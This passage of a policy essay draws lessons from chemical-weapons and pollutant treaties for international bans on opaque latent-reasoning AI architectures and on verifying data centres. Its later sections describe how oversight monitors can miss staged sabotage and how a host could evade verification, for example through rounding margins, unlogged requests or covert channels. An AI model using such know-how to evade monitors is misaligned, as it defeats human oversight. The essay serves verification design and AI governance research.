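Inspectors can also take samples. The OPCW has a portable laboratory for on-site work and a network of outside laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests. When samples leave the site, at least two of these laboratories analyse them, so a finding does not depend on one country's chemists.

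### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. If a member suspects a secret one, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But the government can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment or logging off computers, a concession that would make little sense in a data centre.

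As of the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had ever requested a challenge inspection or the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence, and a country that had hidden its weapons well could claim that a clean result proved its innocence. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

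Members have preferred less confrontational procedures. Several have invited the OPCW to collect samples on their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury attack. In March 2026 France and other members formally requested clarification, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

The OPCW trains for challenge inspections every year, but many members have not made the arrangements that would let a team deploy quickly. By May 2025, 51 had not named an airport or other point where inspectors could enter, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies.

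### What Syria left out

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW experts soon doubted that the declaration was complete, but they could not settle the matter while Bashar al-Assad was in power.

After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, and Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria then declared another production plant, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according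 to a Security Council transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs.

Nineteen questions about Syria's original declaration are still open. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). The search for Syria's chemical weapons also depends on foreign money. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, although an American diplomat said in September that the OPCW's Syria fund covered expected costs through 2027.

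The inspectors were right that Syria was hiding something, but they could find it only after a change of government. The 2023 milestone therefore means only that members have destroyed every stockpile they declared.

### Reasonable grounds to believe

At first, the OPCW could establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint team with the United Nations named culprits until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. Al-Bab (2020) explains that OPCW members then voted to set up their own team, because Russia has no veto in the OPCW. The vote, in June 2018, was 82 to 24.

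This Investigation and Identification Team decides whether a sufficient and reliable body of information gives "reasonable grounds" to believe that somebody carried out an attack. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a similar test before issuing an arrest warrant, but need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The team reports facts to the members, who decide what to do. It is not a court and cannot formally find a country in breach.

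In April 2021 the OPCW's members acted on its findings by suspending Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organization, the first time they had punished a member in this way. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for its gravest findings against states, but the OPCW's members accepted a much lower standard of proof for this modest penalty. An AI treaty could likewise set a lower standard for suspending a member's privileges than for holding it legally responsible.

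### One case, from rust to an airbase

OPCW (2026) sets out the team's case about an attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on the evening of 1 October 2016. Witnesses heard a helicopter and an impact, then smelled something like chlorine-based cleaning products. At least 62 people had symptoms, but nobody died. A ruptured yellow gas cylinder lay near the entrance to caves that an armed opposition group was using.

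The team took 12 samples from the cylinder. Rust from the inside contained a lot of chloride, as it would if the cylinder had stored chlorine. On the outside, rust at the neck had seven times as much chloride as rust on the body. Paint at the neck had 21 times as much of a compound that forms when reactive chlorine meets that kind of paint. Both results fit gas escaping from the top.

The broken brass valve had turned reddish because it had lost zinc, leaving copper on the surface. In experiments, chlorine gas turned brass the same colour within 30 minutes. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly.

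A ballistics expert worked out from the damage that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulations and found that the cylinder could have fallen from a helicopter at 550 metres or higher, or from a plane flying low and unusually slowly. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and the plane would have had to fly a route that did not match their accounts.

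From the cylinder's size and weight, the team identified the helicopter as an Mi-8/17. It then narrowed down where the helicopter could have come from:

- Thirteen airbases were within range.
- Opposition forces held six of them and were not known to fly aircraft.
- Aleppo's airport was too close to the front line for such a mission.
- Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at only four of the remaining six.
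- Witnesses, including at least five people who had been watching for aircraft, pointed to one of those four, Hama Airbase.

The Tiger Forces, a Syrian government unit, controlled several of the helicopters at Hama. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter under the unit's control had dropped the cylinder.

The evidence is strongest at the start of this chain. Several independent tests support the finding that the cylinder released chlorine, while the link to Hama depends largely on witnesses and on ruling out other bases. In September 2025 the new government gave the team Hama's flight records for that day, which showed no matching flight. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its records. That is plausible, but it also means that the team could hardly have used the records to clear the base. The "reasonable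 grounds" standard allows a gap like this in the evidence, which a criminal court might not accept.

### Syria's and Russia's objections

Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons. When the team blamed it for another chlorine attack, the government called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. It also said that a gas attack in an open valley like the one at Kafr Zeita would have served no military purpose. But the cylinder landed beside ventilation openings to the caves, and chlorine is heavier than air, so the gas would tend to sink into them.

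The team also considered whether the government's opponents had staged the attack. Faking the pattern of chemical traces on an empty cylinder would have taken skilled chemists and several substances. A cylinder from an earlier attack would not have matched the evidence, because pale corrosion covers the reddish colour on brass within days, and the colour was still visible 15 hours after the attack. The team knew of no other recent chlorine attack nearby. The cylinder's finned metal frame was also a new design, which government forces used in later attacks. Anyone trying to frame the government would probably have copied a weapon its forces were already known to use.

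Russia objects on legal grounds to the team's existence. Its representative said in TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025) that naming culprits goes beyond the convention, and Russia (2022) refused to recognise the 2018 vote. The OPCW answers that the convention requires the members' conference to oversee the treaty and review compliance. That gives the team a reasonable legal basis. Still, members should settle who may attribute a breach when they write a treaty, before any of them has an ally to protect.

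Russia also disputes the evidence. Its UN ambassador, Nebenzia, says in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing* that evidence from sites that changed hands during the war has no reliable chain of custody, or record of who held it at every stage. He also cites former inspectors in accusing the OPCW of falsifying its report on an attack in Douma. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that the two inspectors behind the complaint had incomplete information.

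The custody objection has some force in the Kafr Zeita case, because the OPCW received the cylinder six months after the attack. Its investigators compared the cylinder with photographs from the scene. The comparison is good evidence that it was the same cylinder, but cannot show everything that happened to it during those six months.

OPCW investigators do not always blame Assad's forces. They attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group. In another case, which Damascus had blamed on the same group, they found no reasonable grounds to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

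### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose. Members may not keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the treaty has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another can only consult that member or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, so analysts could learn little from satellite pictures about what the buildings were for.

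In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could investigate in the city only after that admission. They showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

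Members spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Syria's hidden weapons partly support the first argument. But OPCW inspectors could at least say publicly, for years, that Syria's declaration was inconsistent, whereas nobody had the authority to ask the Soviet Union for a declaration they could check.

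### A purpose test for an AI design

Suppose a treaty banned every AI architecture that lets a model reason at length without readable text, unless the developer had a permitted purpose and used the design on a suitable scale. If ordinary commercial work counted as permitted, the treaty would have the same gap as one modelled on the laser protocol, and would prohibit the design only for developers who chose it to evade oversight. Proving that intent would probably require internal messages or a whistleblower.

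A ban based on purpose works for chlorine because chlorine that stays in a waterworks does not poison anyone. But a model whose reasoning people cannot read is equally hard to oversee whether its owner intends harm or is looking for a cancer drug.

The rule on types and quantities would be more useful because it does not depend on motive. Inspectors could compare how much unreadable computation a system does with how much its stated purpose requires. Nanbeige's makers found that looping more than twice brought little benefit, so a company that ran a similar model with eight loops would have to justify the other six. If greater depth kept improving performance, the rule would restrict much less, because a developer could give a commercial reason for any amount of unreadable computation.

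The treaty could also allow limited research on what it otherwise bans, just as Schedule 1 allows small quantities of banned chemicals so that laboratories can develop antidotes to nerve agents. Researchers could build small latent-reasoning models to learn how to monitor them, but could not use them commercially.

Governments could go further and leave commercial efficiency off the list of permitted purposes. The treaty would then ban deploying the design itself, with exemptions for research and safety work. To justify this, governments would need evidence that the design was harmful. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't have to prove harm, because nobody doubted that the chemicals were poisonous.

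## Toxic chemicals: a standing procedure for finding something harmful

Most chemicals are less obviously harmful than sarin, so governments have to decide case by case whether the evidence justifies a ban. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty with 186 members, gives them a permanent procedure for making these decisions about persistent organic pollutants. These are poisonous carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly, build up in animals and people, and travel long distances. The treaty started with 12 substances, including the insecticide DDT. By September 2024, its members had added all 22 that its expert committee had recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). They added three more in May 2025.

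### From proposal to ban

Article 8 of the *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (Centre for International Law, 2001) sets out the steps. Any member can propose a chemical. The secretariat checks that the proposal is complete and passes it to a review committee of 31 government-nominated experts from around the world.

The committee first screens the chemical for the properties in the table below. If the chemical has them, the committee writes a risk profile and decides whether the chemical's long-range spread is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. It then evaluates possible controls, their costs and the available alternatives, and recommends whether to list the chemical. The committee tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote. A conference of all the members makes the final decision and can ban or restrict the chemical. If the conference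 cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a three-quarters majority of those voting.

| Property | Numerical threshold | Evidence the committee can accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that the chemical lasts long enough to matter |
| Build-up in living things | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water; without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High toxicity, high build-up in other species, or measurements from wildlife |
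| Long-range transport | Half-life above two days in air, for chemicals that travel by air | Measurements far from any source |
| Harm | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate a potential for it |

The half-life is the time it takes for half of a chemical to break down. If the half-life in soil is six months, a quarter of the chemical is left after a year and about 0.1% after five years. Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in fat than in water. A value of 5 means that the chemical becomes 100,000 times as concentrated in octanol, an oily alcohol, as in water.

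The last column lets the committee consider a dangerous chemical that narrowly misses a threshold, but it also gives opponents more to argue about. If the committee rejects a proposal at the screening stage, a member can submit it again, and after a second rejection the conference can overrule the committee.

### What the certainty rule does

Under the treaty, once the committee finds that significant harm is likely, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding". The conference must also make its decision "in a precautionary manner". These rules turn the general principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration into instructions for a particular committee.

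The certainty rule lowers the standard of proof but leaves the burden on those who want the ban. A government that opposes a listing cannot insist on waiting for full certainty. But the committee still has to find that harm is likely, and the treaty doesn't define how much evidence that takes.

### Chlorpyrifos: four years from proposal to listing

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that Dow Chemical first produced commercially in 1965. The *Chlorpyrifos draft risk profile* (2022), written for the review committee (POPRC), estimates that the world uses 50,000 tonnes a year and names China and India as two of the biggest producers. It concludes from studies of people and animals that the chemical can harm the developing brain.

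Some governments had already banned the pesticide under national rules that put the burden of proof on manufacturers. The European Union refused to renew approval for its use on crops, partly because of uncertainty about whether it damages genes. Canada cancelled the remaining products after their manufacturers failed to supply health data it had asked for. But when the EU proposed a worldwide ban in June 2021, the EU had to supply the evidence of harm.

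That evidence was mixed. Chlorpyrifos passed the initial screening in January 2022, but the draft risk profile shows how uncertain several of the properties were:

- Half-lives ranged from a few days to several years, depending on the conditions. The chemical breaks down more slowly in the cold, so it probably lasts a long time in the Arctic.
- Fish studies typically found concentrations 1,000 to 2,000 times those in the water, well below the threshold of 5,000. Laboratory values for log Kow ranged from 4.7 to almost 5.3. The draft relied instead on the chemical's high toxicity, which makes even moderate build-up dangerous.
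- Computer models did not predict that it would travel far. But researchers had found it in Arctic caribou, seals and polar bears, and in the air of Antarctica.

The draft was right to trust the measurements over the models, because finding a chemical in a seal is much better evidence than a prediction that it should not be there. It is harder to show that the small amounts reaching remote places do significant harm. Some committee members did not accept that they would, and the committee postponed its decision in September 2022, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 September 2022* (2022).

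A year later, the campaign group IPEN argued in its *POPRC19 Interventions* (2023) that the treaty does not require a formal risk assessment, and reminded the committee of the certainty rule. The committee then decided that significant harm was likely, according to POPRC's *Chlorpyrifos RME for comments 26 Feb 2024* (2024). The certainty rule did not prevent a year's delay, but it gave supporters a good answer to demands for more evidence.

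### How seven exemptions became 22

The argument then moved from harm to alternatives. In September 2024 the expert who had drafted the evaluation told the committee that chlorpyrifos had alternatives for every use and that 42 countries had already banned it. A Chinese observer replied that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well. Kenya's member wanted time to test some of them in tropical conditions.

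The committee recommended a ban with seven exemptions, including ones for use against certain pests of rice and citrus. Cameroon's member also wanted one for cotton, and Sierra Leone's wanted one for maize. A working group had concluded that both crops had affordable alternatives, so the committee left out both exemptions.

The conference restored the exemptions. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) exempts use against pests on 18 crops, including cotton and maize, and four other uses. Members cited food security and a lack of alternatives proven in their own countries. The Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network complained in *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) that the number of exemptions had tripled without expert review. Indian manufacturers had led strong opposition to the listing with their government's support, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*.

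The ban is due to take effect for most members on 16 December 2026, five and a half years after the EU's proposal. The exemptions then last five years, though the conference can extend them. A member that wants to use an exemption must enter it in a public register.

These exemptions weaken the ban considerably, but they probably made it easier to accept for countries that depend on chlorpyrifos. A ban on a profitable AI design would face similar pressure. Even if experts agreed that the design was harmful, governments might exempt most of the uses that companies cared about.

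### What an outvoted government can do

The three-quarters rule cannot force a ban on an unwilling government. A member has a year to opt out of a new listing, and some members are bound only by listings they expressly accept. If China and India both stayed out of the chlorpyrifos ban, much of the world's production could continue.

A producer in a country that opts out of a ban still loses most of its customers in member countries that accept it, because those members may import the chemical only for disposal or for an exempted use. An AI treaty could similarly stop members from buying services that run on a banned architecture. This would put some pressure on American and Chinese companies even if their governments refused to join, but it would do little about models that companies use only internally.

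### Chrysotile: the harm that members cannot list

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral used in roofing and pipes. Breathing in its fibres can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. It comes under a different treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, which has 167 members and does not ban anything. If members list a chemical, exporters need the importing country's informed consent before shipping it.

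The Rotterdam Convention requires much less evidence than the Stockholm Convention. Its review committee can recommend listing a chemical once it has accepted notices of national bans or restrictions from two different regions. But the members' conference can list the chemical only by consensus, so a single objection can block it.

The committee recommended chrysotile in 2005, and the conference agreed a year later that it met all the criteria. Nine conferences between 2006 and 2023 considered the listing without reaching consensus, according to the Rotterdam Convention's page on chrysotile. A tenth conference also failed to reach consensus in 2025, when six members objected, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The next attempt will be in Panama City, tentatively in April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

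The objectors have changed over the years. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). IndustriALL (2017), a global union federation, named India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe, and said they had commercial interests in asbestos. Canada no longer objected, but other countries did, so chrysotile was still not listed. A scientist quoted in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* called the result "the tyranny of the minority".

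The consensus rule let the six objectors of 2025 stop 161 other members from requiring exporters to ask permission. Under the Stockholm Convention's voting rule, any 18 votes in favour would have defeated them. The conference had accepted the evidence on asbestos 19 years earlier, so more research would not help.

Attempts to change the rule have failed too. In 2017 some members proposed allowing a listing with 75% of the votes, but governments that supported the asbestos trade blocked it, according to Hazards, a magazine on workplace safety. In 2023 others proposed putting blocked chemicals on a separate list that would bind only the countries that accepted it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed.

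### The same chemical under two voting rules

Chlorpyrifos came before both treaties at the same joint meeting in Geneva. On 4 May 2025, members of the Stockholm Convention agreed to ban it. Listing it under the Rotterdam Convention would have required information about it in trade, but on 8 May that conference postponed the listing because Russia disputed that the chemical met the criteria.

The voting rule is probably a large part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it. Opponents of Rotterdam listings say the listings have effects beyond the treaty. The United Nations' food agency treats the pesticides on the list as highly hazardous, and Argentina says private certifiers interpret a listing as a ban, which keeps Argentine farmers out of some markets. Campaigners at the meeting doubted Argentina's claim because major certifiers had already marked the pesticides under discussion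 as hazardous.

Consensus does sometimes work. In 2025 the Rotterdam conference listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and a form of fenthion, after years of delay. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that the countries blocking those two had used the pesticides, whereas almost all the remaining objections come from producers. This is a bad sign for an AI treaty that works by consensus, because the leading developers are in a few powerful countries, each of which could veto findings about its own companies' designs.

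### A sketch for AI architectures

Suppose an AI treaty copied the Stockholm procedure and, like the original, required a design to meet all the screening criteria. These criteria and thresholds are invented, to illustrate what they might look like:

| Property | Invented threshold | Evidence the committee could accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable computation | Opaque serial depth above 20,000 | A channel that lets agents share internal numbers |
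| Build-up | Depth at least doubles when the model works on a task ten times as long | Signs that unwritten reasoning is growing quickly from one generation of models to the next |
| International reach | Customers in more than ten countries, or weights that anyone can download | Internal use to develop models for sale abroad |
| Loss of oversight | Monitors miss at least twice as much staged sabotage as with a readable model of equal ability | A clear mechanism, such as long reasoning that never appears as text |

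An architecture that can reason in numbers indefinitely would easily meet the first two criteria. A model that looped four times might exceed the depth limit, but its depth would barely increase on longer tasks, so the committee would need other evidence of build-up. A small laboratory experiment would fail the test of international reach, so the committee would not restrict it. The Stockholm Convention likewise exempts laboratory-scale research from its bans.

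The committee would write a risk profile for a design that passed, describing which companies use it, what work the models do, what permissions they have and what incidents have occurred. The main evidence of harm would come from a controlled comparison of models that differ only in design. The committee would then decide whether deploying the design was likely to weaken oversight enough to justify international action.

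The evaluation of alternatives would cover whether a readable model could do the same work and how much more it would cost. Governments might, for instance, give a five-year exemption to robots that must react too quickly to write out their reasoning. The conference would make the final decision, by a three-quarters vote if necessary.

A procedure for AI would have to be much faster than the original. If a government had proposed banning a design when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the process had taken as long as it did for chlorpyrifos, the ban would take effect in September 2028. The committee meets once a year and the conference usually every two years, and for AI both would have to meet far more often.

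The Stockholm Convention requires members that assess new pesticides or industrial chemicals to regulate them with the aim of keeping new persistent pollutants off the market, without waiting for an international listing. Under an AI treaty, national regulators could apply the screening criteria to each new design before deployment. The international committee would then mainly settle disputed cases and deal with designs already in use.

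### Repeatable measurements

The Stockholm committee can use standard laboratory methods that anyone with the right equipment can repeat, but published figures for how much chlorpyrifos dissolves in water still range from 0.39 to 1.05 milligrams per litre. Counts of an AI model's depth differ by a similar factor, at least until the parties agree on one method.

Loss of oversight is much harder to measure consistently, because the result depends on which monitor and tasks the testers choose. An AI committee would need a fixed monitor, tasks that developers had never seen, and at least two laboratories that got similar results. It would also have to replace the monitor and the tasks as models improved, while keeping new results comparable with old ones.

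### A stable object

Chlorpyrifos is the same molecule whichever company makes it, so a study of one manufacturer's product applies to the rest. An AI model's behaviour depends on its training as well as its architecture, so an AI committee would need results from several models, preferably by different developers, before it could attribute a harm to the architecture. Developers can also alter an architecture slightly and argue that the finding no longer applies.

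The Stockholm Convention's members faced a milder version of this problem with medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a family of industrial chemicals used in plastics. The committee had to choose between defining them by chlorine content and listing particular molecular formulas. The conference reopened the question in 2025, and the talks ran into a second week, when many delegations' experts had already gone home. The final definition covers straight-chain molecules of the right length that meet either test. An AI treaty could also combine two definitions, such as a depth limit and a description of the forbidden connections, so that a company could not escape the ban by designing around only one.

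### Access to company data

Scientists could look for chlorpyrifos in polar bears without a manufacturer's permission. They can examine open-weight models with similar freedom, but an AI committee would depend on the companies for much of its evidence about closed models such as Astra.

The Stockholm Convention has had trouble even with much less secretive industries. While the committee was reviewing UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, the airline industry assured it that manufacturers were already switching to alternatives in certain tapes and adhesives. The members agreed on a ban in 2023, then learned that nearly 4,000 aircraft for customers in over 60 countries contained the chemical. Each had only eight or nine grams, but the members had to reopen a listing for the first time and add an exemption that lasts until the end of 2030.

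Under the Stockholm Convention, members may not treat information about health and safety as confidential when they exchange it. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for monitoring results and for enough of the architecture to calculate its depth. It could let inspectors see details that would help competitors, but keep those details unpublished. It would also need a penalty for withholding data. Canada's approach to chlorpyrifos would be a good model, because companies that did not supply the evidence lost the right to sell the product.

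## Checking which architecture a data centre is running

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will run a general-purpose AI model with an opaque serial depth above 20,000, the hypothetical limit from the earlier example. Each lets the other send inspectors. The inspectors need to know how long a model can calculate without writing anything, but the host wants to reveal as little as possible about its companies' designs and its army's computers.

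### What a design looks like from outside

Missiles were easier to check than AI architectures are. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft treaty, say the inspectors could weigh large vehicles and x-ray some of them but could not enter the factory. Watching the gate was enough because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed. An architecture is code, and an engineer can replace one model with another in minutes. Changing the depth of an adjustable looped model may take one edit to a settings file.

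The clearest physical trace of looping is extra arithmetic. If the 60-layer transformer from the earlier example uses 100 billion weights for each token, it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Running all the layers twice doubles this to 4 × 10¹¹, and running them four times, which would break the limit, raises it to 8 × 10¹¹.

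Inspectors could try to estimate this figure by dividing the arithmetic the chips did by the number of tokens they produced. Suppose a hall holds 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and they work at 40% of capacity. The ordinary model would produce about 2 million tokens a second and the twice-looped model about 1 million. But if the inspectors count 1 million tokens a second, the chips may instead be running the ordinary model at 20% of capacity, since chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

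A perfect measurement would still be ambiguous, because other techniques also change the amount of arithmetic:

| System | FLOP per written token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with 100 billion active weights | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| The same model, looped twice | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Ordinary model that checks drafted tokens and rejects half | About 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Model with 50 billion active weights, looped twice | 2 × 10¹¹ |

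The third system uses a common method for speeding up answers, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The rejected drafts use computation but never appear in the text. In the last row, the developer has halved the number of active weights to offset the second loop, so the looped model does no more arithmetic than the ordinary one. An unusual figure would give inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove a violation.

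Inspectors need evidence from inside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four parts. In this case, inspectors have to establish that the declared model produced the outputs, that its depth is below the limit, that the declared data centres ran nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres. Most available methods help with only one or two of these.

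### Registering the chips

The MIRI draft would first require each party to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared sites within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Each party would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction.

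A register shows where the chips are, but not what they run. It also lets a rival locate the country's computing power. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a party breaks the agreement, but a defence ministry may consider this a drawback.

Tracking new chips looks feasible with present methods because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Finding chips already sold is harder.

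Inside the declared sites, the MIRI draft would allow resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If these methods could not give enough assurance about some chips, the host would have to switch those chips off. This fallback is strong because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off, whereas confirming that it is running a model with three loops instead of four is much harder.

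### Reading the code

The inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs under the MIRI draft would read the code on site or through secure channels. They would work under supervision and could not take away any files or storage devices. They could check a depth limit by running an automatic calculator on the same code.

This would establish the depth of the code the inspectors saw, but not that the data centre kept using it after they left. It would also expose some of the company's most valuable secrets. The rule against removing files protects a model's weights fairly well, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but it does little to protect an idea for connecting layers, which may fit in a sentence. The method needs only trained inspectors and a secure room, with no new technology, so states could begin with it.

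Redwood Research proposes a way to confirm depth without showing anyone the design. Companies would work with outside evaluators to report the approximate depths of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. The evaluators would interview employees, who would also have a way to report false figures to them. Each company would publish its counting method, the greatest depth among models in significant use, and the depth of models that its own staff use widely.

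Redwood also suggests a behavioural test that could serve as a cross-check. Evaluators would compare how much a new design improves a model's ability to work without writing with how much it improves the model's overall ability. If the ability to work without writing rose much more than it had in the past for a similar overall gain, a low declared depth would look suspicious.

Depth suits this approach because a company can disclose one number without revealing much about how it reached it. But Redwood wrote the proposal for AI companies and outside evaluators, not for hostile governments. Employees may go to prison for contradicting a government about a secret programme, a worse penalty than the job loss they might face for contradicting a company. A rival state would therefore be unwise to rely on such interviews alone.

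### Recomputing a sample of the work

The host could log every request and answer so that inspectors can check that the declared model is the one in use. Inspectors would choose log entries at random, and a computer that both sides trust would run the declared model on the same requests. If the host had secretly used a model with more loops, the new answers should differ from the logged ones.

Rounding complicates this comparison. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips split large sums in various ways, so rerunning the same computation may not give exactly the same result. The audit method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts small numerical differences, but a cheat may be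 able to hide something within them.

The margin may be unnecessary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs matched to the last bit when certain conditions stayed the same, including the type of chip, the software, the number format and how many requests the chips processed together. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts, bit for bit, the results that several types of Nvidia chip give for a model with 4 billion weights. Inspectors would therefore not necessarily need the same chips as the host.

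The rounding errors then serve as a fingerprint of the software and hardware. They can also help reveal secret requests that the host processed alongside declared ones, because the number of requests processed together usually affects the rounding. The host would have to log only one extra number per forward pass. But when models were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests stopped affecting the rounding, so a secret request processed with them would leave no trace in the declared answers.

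The number of checks needed depends on what share of the host's records is false. If that share is p, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of records are false, however many records there are in total. If only one record in a million is false, a similar chance takes about 3 million checks. Sampling would therefore work well against a company that served its customers with a banned model, but badly against a laboratory that used one for a few important tasks.

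A rerun needs the model's weights and the users' requests, which neither side will send to the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, suggests that rivals create a data centre that both have verified, where they can run such checks without seeing the private data. Baker and colleagues still list building trusted clusters as an unsolved problem.

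Cryptography might make a shared data centre unnecessary. The host could produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the weights. But proving a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights takes almost 15 minutes, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). A leading system for proving whole answers handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. The hall in the example produces 2 million tokens a second, so it would need at least 690,000 such machines to prove all its output.

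Proving only a sample of the answers is far more realistic. If the inspectors chose 3,200 answers of 500 tokens each, one machine would take six to 13 days to prove them. Frontier models would take longer because they are much larger, but the host could use more machines. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reduce the computation. The host commits in advance to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals a few entries along randomly chosen paths through it. This gives statistical evidence instead of a full proof.

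### Recording and limiting network traffic

Checking a sample is useful only if the host has left nothing out of the log. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the company kept the data. When the inspectors picked a hash, the company would have to produce matching data for a rerun.

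Splitters in the cables would let the host confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors. The device would also smooth the timing of messages and overwrite spare fields in them, because a host could use either to smuggle out information. But smoothing the timing would remove a clue about depth, since a model with more loops takes longer per token on the same chips.

So far this is only a design. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a small group is already working on broadly similar technology. A device that could withstand a determined government would need much more testing. It would also catch only what leaves the building, so the host could still do secret work inside and try to carry the results out another way.

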